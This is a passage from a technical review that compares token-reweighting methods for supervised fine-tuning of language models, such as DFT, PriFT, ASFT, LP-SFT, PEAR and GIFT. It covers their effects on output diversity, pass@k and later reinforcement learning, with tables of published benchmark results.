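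One experiment computed the loss weights using a moving average of the model's parameters. At each step, the average keeps a fraction ρ of its old value and takes the rest from the current model, so ρ = 0 gives DFT and ρ = 1 gives PriFT-prob. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Pass@16 generally rose with ρ, and no average beat the frozen base model. If noise in the loss weights were the whole problem, a slow average should have done as well as the frozen model. But a slower average both weakens the feedback between the model and its loss weights and keeps those weights closer to their starting values, so this ablation does not show which of the two effects matters.

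The contaminated-reference test removes the feedback. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on different numbers of medical questions, froze each checkpoint, and used it to weight the training of a fresh copy of the base model on 10,000 other questions. All these weights were fixed, but their quality differed greatly. Using a reference trained on only 2,000 examples produced a substantially worse model than using the untouched base model as the reference, and references with more training eventually did worse than DFT's online weights. Performance fell less when the references were trained with ordinary SFT.

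DFT training pushes many of the reference model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a new model trained with that reference receives polarised weights from its first step, whereas an online run begins with the base model's milder weights. This suggests that polarised weights do harm even when nothing reinforces them further. But the test measured accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether such a reference also lowers pass@k.

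There is some evidence that a fixed reference improves pass@k even when it is not the model's own starting point. With frozen weights from the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a Pass@16 of 59.93, which is 5.7 points above DFT but 3.8 below the result with its own base model's weights. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, weights from the mathematics-trained model of the same size did slightly better than its own, at 47.33 against 46.13. These are single runs, but the 5.7-point gap is well beyond the usual variation.

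Wang and colleagues then froze the weights in three other rules. Each cell gives Avg@16, then Pass@16, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Rule | Online weights | Frozen weights | Change in Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 31.41 / 54.23 | 31.38 / 63.71 | +9.5 |
| IDFT | 30.98 / 54.51 | 31.84 / 60.10 | +5.6 |
| TALR | 31.95 / 57.41 | 30.73 / 62.00 | +4.6 |
| EAFT | 17.58 / 50.22 | 17.75 / 51.02 | +0.8 |

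The first three rules, whose weights rise with the token's probability, all gained several points of Pass@16 from freezing the weights. Freezing barely changed the results of EAFT, which weights by entropy alone and so has no loop in which a more probable token gains ever more weight than the alternatives. TALR gained less than DFT, possibly because its floor limits how much weight a token can lose as its probability falls. The feedback explanation predicts this pattern, but a general benefit from fixed weights would not obviously produce it.

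In a medical experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues trained only on the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. With online weights, this rule corrects itself, because tokens drop out as they become likelier and return if they become less likely. Freezing the selection using the base model's probabilities still raised accuracy from 33.78% to 35.68%. So the base model's probabilities can be a better guide to useful tokens even without a self-reinforcing loop, at least for accuracy.

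### Keeping online weights but limiting the distance

Unlike PriFT-prob, Anchored SFT (ASFT) keeps DFT's online weight and adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) justify the method in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* with a theory about how DFT relates to RL.

They start from the same RL problem as Wu and colleagues, which rewards only exact matches with the demonstration. The inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which becomes an equality only at u = 1, gives a lower bound on the expected reward for any auxiliary distribution q over answers. Apart from terms that do not depend on the model being trained, the bound is proportional to the average over demonstrations of

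(q / data probability) · log p

If q is the data distribution, the weight in brackets is 1 and training on the bound is SFT. If q is proportional to the data probability times the model's current probability, training on the bound is DFT with a weight on each whole answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model's probability varies across demonstrations.

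The drawback is that the feedback loop described earlier makes likely demonstrations dominate q, so the model effectively learns from fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues argue that this drift also loosens the bound, which is tight only when u, the model's probability of an answer divided by q, equals 1.

That last step looks doubtful. With their definition of q, the model's probability of the individual answer cancels out of the ratio, leaving the average probability over all the demonstrations divided by that answer's share of the data. Uneven probabilities alone would therefore not loosen the bound. The argument about learning from fewer demonstrations does not depend on that step. But like Wu and colleagues' derivation, the theory concerns whole answers, not single tokens. A tighter bound on the chance of matching a demonstration is also no reason to expect a model to keep several correct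 solutions.

The ASFT loss is

ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ · KL(base model ‖ current model)

with λ = 0.05 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. This form of the KL divergence is large when the current model has almost abandoned a token that the base model supported. In the 60/40 example with a 30/70 start, the penalty balances DFT's push at about 84% for A, where DFT alone would reach 100%. The penalty also raises the logit of any token that has fallen below its base probability, including one that never appears in the demonstrations.

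In the *PriFT* comparison, ASFT scored 60.85 on Pass@16 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 7.0 points above DFT, and both methods had an accuracy of 35.9%. ASFT's Pass@16 averaged 62.23 over three seeds. On Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its Pass@16 was about 5 points higher than DFT's, but its accuracy was 1.4 and 3.6 points lower, respectively. PriFT-prob scored higher than ASFT on both measures for all three models. It also needs less memory, because ASFT's full-vocabulary penalty generally requires a second copy of the model during training.

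Zhu and colleagues measured mean accuracy, not pass@k, and included SFT with a KL penalty as a control. After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.15% with SFT, 19.22% with SFT and the penalty, 26.04% with DFT and 30.50% with ASFT. For LLaMA-2-7B trained on 10,000 medical examples, the scores, in the same order, were 33.37%, 30.95%, 29.19% and 42.03%. The penalty did not help SFT, so in ASFT it probably corrects a problem that DFT's weighting introduces.

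ASFT has since been used on a much larger model. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (August 2026), Du, Kamble and colleagues describe how the company Writer trained GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to plan and use software tools. They chose ASFT with a KL weight of 0.1 after twelve trial runs that compared objectives, data and learning rates. The resulting model, Palmyra x6, had higher mean scores than Writer's previous default model on six benchmarks, but the report doesn't give token entropy or pass@k. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the new base model, the data and the training rule.

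Palmyra's penalty also protects diversity less than the original does. Du and colleagues estimate the KL divergence only from the demonstrated tokens. At each position, the estimate depends only on the demonstrated token's probabilities under the base and current models. If the two are equal, the estimate is zero, even if the probabilities of other tokens have changed. The penalty therefore restrains the demonstrated token without directly protecting any particular alternative. Du and colleagues also trained for a single pass at a low learning rate, which may have limited the drift by itself.

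### Changing the rule for part of the distribution

Group Fine-Tuning (*GFT*; Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies DFT's weight only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold τ. It multiplies the loss on each of those tokens by the token's probability and leaves the loss on more likely tokens unchanged. GFT also collects eight answers to each question, drawn from the demonstrations, a stronger model and the model being trained, then scores them and favours those that score above the group's average.

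An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B removed the group scores and kept the threshold. Accuracy was 63.91% on a standard mathematics set and 35.78% on AMC 2023, close to DFT's 64.35% and 36.40% and above SFT's 60.66% and 31.25%. The full method reached 70.50% and 46.09%, so most of its advantage over DFT comes from the group scores.

Giving full weight only to tokens above a probability threshold would not necessarily preserve more diversity. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best in Gan and colleagues' accuracy tests. Two competing tokens cannot both exceed 0.7, so at least one always has a reduced weight. In the 60/40 example, A would still end with all the probability. A threshold of 0.3 would leave both tokens with full weight and keep the split.

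Gan and colleagues report scores labelled Pass@128 and Pass@256, on which GFT beats both GRPO and training on a stronger model's answers. These scores are almost certainly mean accuracies. The base model's average falls from 24.52 to 24.12 as k doubles, whereas true pass@k should rise. On a set of word problems about tables, GFT's "Pass@128" is 85.31 and its mean accuracy is 85.24. The scores therefore give no evidence about coverage. Gan and colleagues also did not measure entropy, but inferred from GFT's design that it would be higher.

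LP-SFT, introduced by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *PriFT*), trains on every demonstrated token at full weight and adds a penalty to protect the alternatives. At each position, it takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, removes the demonstrated one, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A KL penalty then keeps the current model's proportions among these alternatives close to the base model's.

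For example, suppose the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2. Training can raise the demonstrated token to 0.9 without any penalty, as long as the alternatives end at 0.06 and 0.04. If one alternative falls much faster than the other, the penalty pushes it back up. LP-SFT lets entropy fall and preserves only the relative probabilities of the alternatives. When there is only one serious alternative, LP-SFT does little to keep its probability from falling.

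The table below shows MATH-500 results after training on UltraFeedback, the general instruction dataset. Training on this data with DFT eliminated about 70% of the base model's plausible alternatives. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.66 / 79.20 | 45.16 / 81.00 | 10.76 / 45.80 |
| DFT | 37.75 / 59.60 | 40.27 / 59.80 | 5.16 / 16.60 |
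| ASFT | 40.86 / 74.00 | 46.06 / 77.60 | 8.45 / 35.60 |
| LP-SFT | 50.15 / 83.40 | 54.71 / 87.60 | 9.41 / 42.00 |

DFT's deficit in pass@16 was about 20 points or more on all three models, much larger than after training on mathematics. These runs made three passes over the data, not one, and DFT showed no compensating gain in mathematical accuracy. ASFT recovered much of the loss but stayed below SFT. LP-SFT beat every other method here on the Qwen models but trailed SFT on Llama, where the base model's preferences were probably a less reliable guide.

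The same Qwen3-14B runs show the trade-off on code. On HumanEval+, DFT scored higher than SFT with one sample (68.08% to 64.94%) but lower with ten (74.17% to 86.84%). LP-SFT scored higher than both, with 74.30% for one sample and 92.31% for ten.

LP-SFT eliminated 0.8% to 1.8% of the plausible alternatives, compared with 3.7% to 13.3% for SFT. The link between surviving alternatives and pass@k is therefore not a coincidence of one method. LP-SFT shows that protecting alternatives can help both measures. But it changes SFT, not DFT, and nobody in this comparison added its penalty to DFT's weight, so the result doesn't identify which part of DFT removes alternatives.

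Matching a model's whole distribution is a poor way to keep diversity. In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to copy Qwen2.5-Math-7B's probabilities for tokens other than the demonstrated one, while keeping the frozen weight on the demonstrated token. As they increased the strength of this copying from zero to full, accuracy fell from 30.44% to 11.80% and Pass@16 from 59.93 to 48.64. At full strength, the loss no longer depends on the demonstrated token, so the student learns only to imitate a teacher that has not been fine-tuned on the demonstrations. LP-SFT avoids this because its penalty never works against learning the demonstrated token.

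### What a weight cannot do

In September 2026, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* criticised the whole family of rules. Li and colleagues argue that the weights in DFT, ProFit and EAFT can suppress or amplify a token's update but never reverse it, which is the limit noted earlier. If fine-tuning on a token has taught the model something harmful, no weight on that token will teach the opposite. Their claim covers only the token's direct update, since updates from other examples can still undo the change through shared parameters.

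The limit matters for diversity because no such weight can directly raise the probability of a valid alternative that no demonstration contains. ASFT and LP-SFT can push that probability back up because their penalties act on tokens outside the demonstration. PriFT-prob cannot do this directly, but it has a higher Pass@16 than ASFT in the mathematics comparison. A large improvement over DFT therefore does not require a signed update.

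Li and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, is the set of entropy-lowering gates described earlier and is not designed for diversity. Its Avg@16 was 43.60% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 6.08 points above DFT's, and 36.57% on Qwen3-4B-Base, 1.91 points above DFT's.

In their analysis of a model with one correct and one incorrect outcome, lowering entropy strengthens the helpful features only if the correct outcome is already more likely. Otherwise it reinforces the error. This suggests that if a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, lowering entropy would make every further attempt less useful.

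### Feedback, distance and lost signal

Of the explanations, loss of signal on rare tokens fits these results worst. PriFT-prob starts with the same small weights on unlikely tokens as DFT, and PriFT-mass ignores many of those tokens, but both have a much higher Pass@16 than DFT. Losing signal on tokens that become rare during training seems to be what matters, and that is part of the feedback explanation.

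Distance from the base model also matters, but staying close to it is not enough to improve Pass@16. SFT stayed much closer to the base model than DFT did in the medical measurements, but in mathematics its Pass@16 was no better than DFT's on most models. ASFT, which limits the distance while keeping online weights, recovered about half of PriFT-prob's advantage over DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That gain may partly reflect weaker feedback, because a penalty that stops a token's probability from falling also preserves its weight.

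Feedback is the best-supported explanation, based on the direct comparison of DFT with PriFT-prob and the contrast between EAFT and the other frozen rules. The contaminated-reference test leaves open how feedback does harm. A fixed set of polarised weights was enough to damage accuracy in medicine, so the continuing loop may matter mainly because it produces such weights. Repeating that test on mathematics and measuring Pass@16 would settle this. If a frozen but contaminated reference lowered Pass@16 as much as DFT does, polarised weights would be enough to cause the narrowing. If Pass@16 stayed high, the narrowing would depend on weights that keep changing with the model.

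## Reinforcement learning started from rescaled checkpoints

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with RL, so they care most about the score after both stages. RL with a correctness check can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes samples. If DFT has made some correct answers too rare to appear, RL should improve the model less, even if the model starts with higher accuracy.

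In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-8B-Base on the same demonstrations with SFT, DFT and their two frozen-reference rules. They then ran the same RL procedure, DAPO, from each checkpoint, using about 17,400 mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned +1 and an incorrect one −1, with a further penalty for overlong answers. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 128 problems and, for each problem, 32 answers from the smaller model or 16 from the larger.

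| Starting checkpoint | Avg@16 before | After | Gain | Pass@16 before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 17.84 | 32.22 | +14.4 | 50.28 | 61.58 | +11.3 |
| 1.5B, DFT | 31.41 | 35.22 | +3.8 | 54.23 | 59.13 | +4.9 |
| 1.5B, PriFT-prob | 31.38 | 38.64 | +7.3 | 63.71 | 65.96 | +2.3 |
| 1.5B, PriFT-mass | 32.69 | 38.96 | +6.3 | 64.52 | 67.23 | +2.7 |
| 8B, SFT | 23.22 | 42.67 | +19.5 | 55.03 | 70.24 | +15.2 |
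| 8B, DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | +3.3 | 57.41 | 59.40 | +2.0 |
| 8B, PriFT-prob | 36.65 | 46.23 | +9.6 | 63.77 | 70.16 | +6.4 |
| 8B, PriFT-mass | 39.21 | 47.65 | +8.4 | 65.58 | 67.58 | +2.0 |

Different checkpoints often score highest before RL, gain most from it and score highest afterward. Before RL, PriFT-mass is best on both models and both measures, and DFT is ahead of SFT throughout. SFT gains most from RL in every case. After RL, PriFT-mass has the highest accuracy on both models, while SFT and PriFT-prob are level on Pass@16 for the larger model.

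Whether SFT or DFT scores higher after RL depends on the model. On the 8B model, SFT overtakes DFT by 3.0 points in accuracy and 10.8 points in Pass@16. On the 1.5B model, DFT stays 3.0 points ahead in accuracy but falls 2.5 points behind in Pass@16. After RL, the 8B DFT model's Pass@16 is still 7 points below the untouched base model's, while the 8B SFT model's is nearly 4 points above it.

### How much a low start explains

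The SFT checkpoint's 19.5-point gain from RL is not enough to show that DFT leaves a model with little room to improve. A checkpoint with a low score has more to gain, and the 8B SFT model was less accurate than its own base model, so RL could recover lost accuracy. RL also sharpens a model's output distribution, which raises accuracy at temperature 1.0, and DFT had already done much of that sharpening.

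DFT and PriFT-prob make a fairer comparison because they started RL with almost the same accuracy, although PriFT-prob had a much higher Pass@16. PriFT-prob then gained about twice as much as DFT on the smaller model and about three times as much on the larger. The two rules differ only in that PriFT-prob freezes the weight. This is the best evidence that DFT leaves less room for RL to improve the model. It does not prove that lost diversity is the reason, since freezing the weight also seems to do less damage to the model's other abilities.

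Lost diversity would have this effect because GRPO and DAPO learn about correctness only from groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. In the earlier ten-problem example, model A solved each problem some of the time, while the more accurate model B nearly always solved four and never solved the rest. With 16 answers per problem, A produces a mixed group on nearly all ten problems, but B on only 2.2 on average.

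Before RL, the 8B DFT model was right on about 63% of its attempts at test problems that it solved at least once, compared with 42% for SFT. This puts it closer to model B than the SFT model was. Wang and colleagues did not report how many groups were mixed during RL, so their results don't test the explanation directly.

They also ran RL only once from each checkpoint and did not try it from the base model. Pass@16 already varied by about a point between seeds after the supervised stage, and RL adds more variation. The 10.8-point gap on the 8B model is probably not due to chance, but the 2.5-point gap on the 1.5B model could be.

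The runs may not have levelled off. Wang and colleagues gave each run the same amount of compute instead of training to convergence, and 100 steps of 128 problems are about three-quarters of one pass through the data. If the 1.5B SFT model was still improving faster than the DFT model when training stopped, a longer run might have removed DFT's remaining lead in accuracy.

### A slow start and a later lead

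With Proximal SFT, the length of the RL run did affect the ranking. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind ASFT) borrows its central idea from PPO. The method compares a demonstrated token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the current probability is more than 1 + ε times the copy's (ε = 0.28 in the main runs), the token has no further effect until the copy is refreshed.

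While the ratio is near 1, Proximal SFT has the same gradient as SFT, so unlikely tokens keep their full weight. It limits how fast a token's probability can rise. At 28% per refresh, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 16 refreshes, while a token that starts above 0.78 can never reach the limit. Proximal SFT therefore slows the learning of unlikely tokens, as DFT does, but it does not reduce a token's weight when the token becomes rare. The tokens that reached the limit were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a change of approach in long reasoning.

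Zhu and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical solutions and then applied DAPO. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | SFT, before and after RL | Proximal SFT, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.99, 52.40 | 46.98, 53.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.80, 40.53 | 35.93, 41.77 |

On both models, Proximal SFT started RL about a point behind SFT in accuracy and finished about a point ahead. Its accuracy rose more steeply only later in training, so stopping early would have reversed the ranking. Its entropy was higher than SFT's throughout RL.

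The final margins are small, and Zhu and colleagues chose the checkpoints that scored best on these benchmarks, which inflates the results of both methods. Proximal SFT had a larger lead outside mathematics, at 4.2 points on the Qwen model and 8.8 on Llama. Most of this lead came from the supervised stage, since it was already 3.4 and 8.8 points before RL. These experiments did not include DFT.

The reversal was much larger when the second stage was DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares answers to difficult requests, DPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 17.9% to 26.5% when it followed SFT, and from 11.4% to 36.4% when it followed Proximal SFT. Doubling the number of Proximal SFT steps raised the score before DPO to 17.4% but lowered the score after it to 30.2%. DPO does not need the model to find correct answers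 by sampling, so the size of this effect may not carry over to RL.

### Weighting a token by what follows it

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a weight designed for the model's later use in RL. The method, PEAR, asks how likely the model would be to continue as the demonstration does after a given token. For an answer of T tokens, the weight on token t is

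Gₜ = γ^(T−t) · Πⱼ (model's probability of token j ÷ generator's probability of token j)

The product runs over all tokens after t, and the generator is the model that wrote the demonstrations. The factor γ, set to 0.999, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Training on tokens helps little if the model would almost never continue from them as the demonstration does, because RL will rarely sample that path.

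PEAR leaves a token's own probability out of its weight, so an unlikely first step can keep a large weight if the model assigns high probability to the rest of the solution. DFT would give that step almost no weight. Such a step could preserve a second way of solving a problem. Multiplying ratios over hundreds of tokens is unstable, so PEAR limits each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35 and the final weight to between about 0.00005 and 148.

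The mathematics experiments fine-tuned the models for one pass on 100,000 correct solutions generated by Qwen3-8B, then trained them with GRPO. The figures below are accuracies after RL, averaged over five benchmarks, with 64 answers per problem.

| Model | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
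| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

PEAR also had a higher average Pass@8 on all four models, by 33 points on the DeepSeek-distilled model and by 4 to 6 points on the others. The DeepSeek-distilled model had already learned to reason from another model's solutions. After SFT and GRPO, it solved AIME 2024 problems on 1% of attempts, so SFT had probably damaged abilities that PEAR left intact. The smaller gains on the other models are a better guide to what PEAR usually adds.

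In further tests on mathematics and logic puzzles, PEAR outperformed both DFT and Proximal SFT after RL. On the puzzles, even the worst PEAR setting beat both baselines. These results do not settle whether DFT is a better or worse starting point for RL than SFT.

A related test weighted each token by its own ratio, the model's probability of the token divided by the generator's. Like DFT's weight, this ratio rises with the model's probability. After GRPO, this version scored 1 point above SFT on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, 5 points below on the 1.7B model, 1 below on the 4B and 6 below on the 8B. The same limits on each ratio kept the weights between 0.92 and 1.35, so the reweighting was far milder than DFT's. Such a small change seems unlikely to lower the score by 6 points, so variation between runs may account for part of the difference.

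### Other probability weights before RL

The puzzle experiments cover more of the rules discussed earlier. They use SynLogic, a generator of logic games with automatic checks. The table gives single-sample accuracy before and after GRPO. Two of the rules ignore demonstrated tokens whose probability is below a threshold. On the remaining tokens, one uses SFT's loss, like ProFit, and the other uses a loss equivalent to DFT's.

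| First stage | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.5%, then 30.0% | 10.0%, then 42.5% |
| TALR | 8.75%, then 13.75% | 13.75%, then 36.4% |
| Probability family, (1 − p^α)/α | 8.75%, then 21.25% | 32.5%, then 33.75% |
| Threshold with DFT's loss | 13.75%, then 18.75% | 37.5%, then 42.5% |
| Threshold with SFT's loss | 20.0%, then 10.0% | 33.75%, then 58.76% |
| PEAR | 20.0%, then 45.0% | 32.5%, then 63.75% |

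TALR and the probability family scored below SFT after RL on both models. On the 4B model, the probability family had more than three times SFT's accuracy before RL, but it gained almost nothing from RL and finished about 9 points behind SFT. DFT showed a similar pattern on Qwen3-8B-Base in *PriFT*.

The clearest contrary result comes from the threshold with SFT's loss, which ignores unlikely tokens. On the 4B model, RL from this checkpoint ended 16 points above RL from the SFT checkpoint, so ignoring those tokens gave RL a better start. On the 1.7B model, it ended 20 points below SFT and lower than where it began. A stronger model may already be good enough at the puzzles that the ignored tokens matter less, but one run on each model cannot establish that.

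These scores are rough. Most are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles and a standard error of about 5 points on each score. A second PEAR run on the 1.7B model fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, below SFT's final score. Some published figures are also inconsistent. For example, SFT's Pass@128 on the 1.7B model is 20.0%, below its Pass@8 of 27.5%, although extra attempts at the same puzzles cannot reduce the number solved.

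Adding a KL penalty to SFT to keep the model near its base helped only when the penalty was weak. On the 1.7B model, accuracy after GRPO was 42.75% with a coefficient of 0.03, 22.5% with 0.3 and 8.75% with 1.0. A model held close to its base learns less from the demonstrations, which were very important for these puzzles.

On a different puzzle collection, Enigmata, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 8.0% with RL alone, compared with 49.5% when RL followed SFT on SynLogic and 59.8% when it followed PEAR. The base model had lost no diversity to fine-tuning, but it presumably solved too few puzzles for RL to build on. A good starting checkpoint for RL therefore needs to produce some correct answers, with enough variety among them.

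### Softer targets

When a context has only one demonstration, SFT and DFT both push the demonstrated token's probability towards 1. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a less extreme target. It takes the base model's distribution at each position, adds a constant β to the demonstrated token's logit, and trains the model to match the result. In this target, the other tokens' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another as in the base model.

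If β multiplies the odds by nine, for example, a demonstrated token with a base probability of 0.1 has a target probability of 0.5. In the earlier 60/40 example with a 30/70 start, the optimum for A is about 49% under this β, compared with 100% under DFT. GIFT's target depends only on the base model, so there is no feedback loop that could keep shifting the probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues justify the method by pointing to the KL penalty that RL often applies for moving away from the starting checkpoint. They argue that this penalty is large when the model explores from a sharp starting distribution. It may be small in practice. Raising a token's probability from 0.1% to 50% at one position adds about 2.8 to the KL divergence, so with the coefficient of 0.01 that *PriFT* used, the penalty is under 0.03, compared with a reward difference of 2 between correct and incorrect answers in that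 paper. A larger obstacle to exploration is that a token with a probability of 0.1% seldom appears in the samples.

The GIFT experiments used 10,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 for six passes of supervised training and another 10,000 problems for one pass of GRPO. The results are single-sample accuracies averaged over four mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| First stage | Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO |
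|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.06% | 34.12% |
| Proximal SFT | 56.33% | 35.47% |
| GIFT | 59.55% | 39.07% |

Before RL, SFT was slightly more accurate than GIFT on Qwen2.5-7B with one sample, but GIFT gained more from extra samples. After RL, GIFT led by 4.5 points on that model, so the final ranking again followed the gain from sampling more closely than the initial accuracy. Part of that lead comes from very few problems, since GIFT's 10-point advantage on an AIME competition is only three problems out of 30.

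Zhao and colleagues also started GRPO from DFT and ASFT checkpoints and report "severe degradation" for both. This is the most negative result for DFT as a starting point for RL. They trained for six passes, compared with one in *PriFT*, which probably hurt DFT. ASFT's degradation is more surprising, because its penalty had restored a good part of the lost Pass@16 in the earlier mathematics comparison.

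*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CurioSFT, which adds a second loss to SFT that pulls the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions. This version comes from a slowly updated copy of the model at a raised temperature. CurioSFT flattens mainly the positions where the copy is already uncertain. The target entropy is about 0.05 higher than the copy's where the copy's entropy is 0.1, and about 0.4 higher where it is 2. Predictions of facts and forced tokens therefore stay nearly fixed, while the model keeps several options where the text could continue in different ways.

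In the CurioSFT experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for three passes on 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. The reported average improvement in the RL stage was 5.0 points. Before RL, CurioSFT averaged 51.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.5% for SFT and 48.4% for DFT.

DFT tied with SFT in that comparison, although it had led by about 12 points in the earlier tests on the same model. Those tests sampled at temperature 1.0, whereas this one used 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. Entropy was also nearly the same after both methods, at 0.29 for DFT and 0.31 for SFT, compared with 0.15 for the base model. The tie fits the suspicion that a lower temperature gives SFT much of DFT's advantage, but the long demonstrations and extra passes could also explain it. DFT does not always give RL a more accurate or noticeably lower-entropy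 starting point.

### Whether the best model to use is also the best start

The experiments suggest that accuracy before RL is a poor guide to accuracy after it. DFT lost its lead over SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base after RL, while Proximal SFT and GIFT both started slightly behind SFT and overtook it. These results do not show that the best weights before RL differ from the best weights for a model used directly. If they did differ, developers would have to choose a weighting rule according to whether RL came next.

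The puzzle results give a rough estimate of how poorly accuracy before GRPO predicts accuracy after it. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.4 across the 12 runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 0.5 across the eight on Qwen3-4B-Base. A value of 1 would mean that GRPO left the order of the runs unchanged, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. With so few runs and such a small test, neither value is clearly different from zero.

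A single rule can still be best at both stages, even though the ranking can change. In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues got the highest accuracy with PriFT-mass both before and after RL, on both models. CurioSFT also improved both the supervised model and the later RL result. DFT's weakness as a starting point for RL may therefore come from its online weight, which freezing can fix, rather than from a general conflict between performance before and after RL.

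The puzzle results give more support to the idea that high accuracy before RL and high accuracy after it are conflicting goals. The most accurate 4B model before RL, trained with a threshold and DFT's loss, scored 37.5%, but after RL it was 21 points behind PEAR. However, the two training rules differ in almost every respect, including what information they use. A direct test would vary one setting, such as the exponent α in the probability family, and repeat the same RL run from each checkpoint. If the best α before RL differed from the best α after it by more than the variation between runs, the two goals would conflict at least within that family.

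## Whether low entropy before reinforcement learning predicts a worse result

DFT's weighting rule changed the starting model's accuracy, entropy and pass@k together, so the RL experiments with DFT cannot show whether low entropy alone leads to a worse result. Other researchers have changed a model's starting entropy by fine-tuning for longer, pretraining with a different loss or learning from a larger model. If low entropy is itself harmful, it should also predict a worse result in those experiments.

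### When every answer gets the same reward

Because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, a problem contributes nothing to the gradient when all the answers in its group get the same reward. For a model that solves the problem with probability p and samples g independent answers, the chance of such an uninformative group is

(1 − p)^g + p^g

The first term is the chance that every answer fails, and the second is the chance that every answer succeeds. With eight answers, the total is about 0.8% at a success rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.01. Sampling 32 answers only lowers the total to 72% at a success rate of 0.01. With eight answers, the total is also 92% at a success rate of 0.99, but by then the model has almost nothing left to learn from the problem.

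Entropy does not appear in this formula. Suppose a model writes a 500-token solution in which every token is certain except one, where it is equally likely to choose a correct or an incorrect method. Its mean token entropy is about 0.001, yet 99% of its groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers. A model that spread its probability over thousands of different wrong answers would have far higher entropy but would never produce an informative group.

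In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (RLVR is RL with automatically checked rewards), Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate that most groups are uninformative when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, or 4.2% for groups of 16. They compare these thresholds with a model's average success rate, which can mislead because the formula applies to one problem at a time. In the earlier ten-problem example, model B's average of 38% suggests that 2% of groups of eight are uninformative, but the true figure is 87%, mainly because B never solves six of the problems.

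### Where lower entropy went with a worse result

Aphale and Liu varied the starting point by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for different lengths of time on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took five checkpoints from each of three random seeds and trained all 15 with the same 400 steps of GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. They tested the resulting models on 40 problems from HumanEval+. The table gives averages over the seeds.

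| Passes over the SFT data | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Across the 15 checkpoints, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with pass@1 before RL and +0.69 with entropy before RL, after adjusting for differences between seeds. The checkpoint with the best average pass@1 before RL was the worst starting point for RL.

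The correlation with entropy may only reflect the length of fine-tuning, which affected everything else in the table. At 3.8 passes, entropy was higher than at 1.9 or 2.9, but the result was worse than at either, so in those comparisons the result worsened with longer training, not with lower entropy. The entropy figure also covers only the first token the model would write after the prompt.

Much of the gap in the last column disappeared in a more careful test with 128 samples per problem. Pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the shortest fine-tuning and 55.3% for the longest, and the best result was 64.3%, at 1.9 passes. In this test, RL lowered pass@10 from all five starting points, by 1.7 to 14.8 percentage points. The longest fine-tuning still led to the largest loss, so the effect has the same direction as before.

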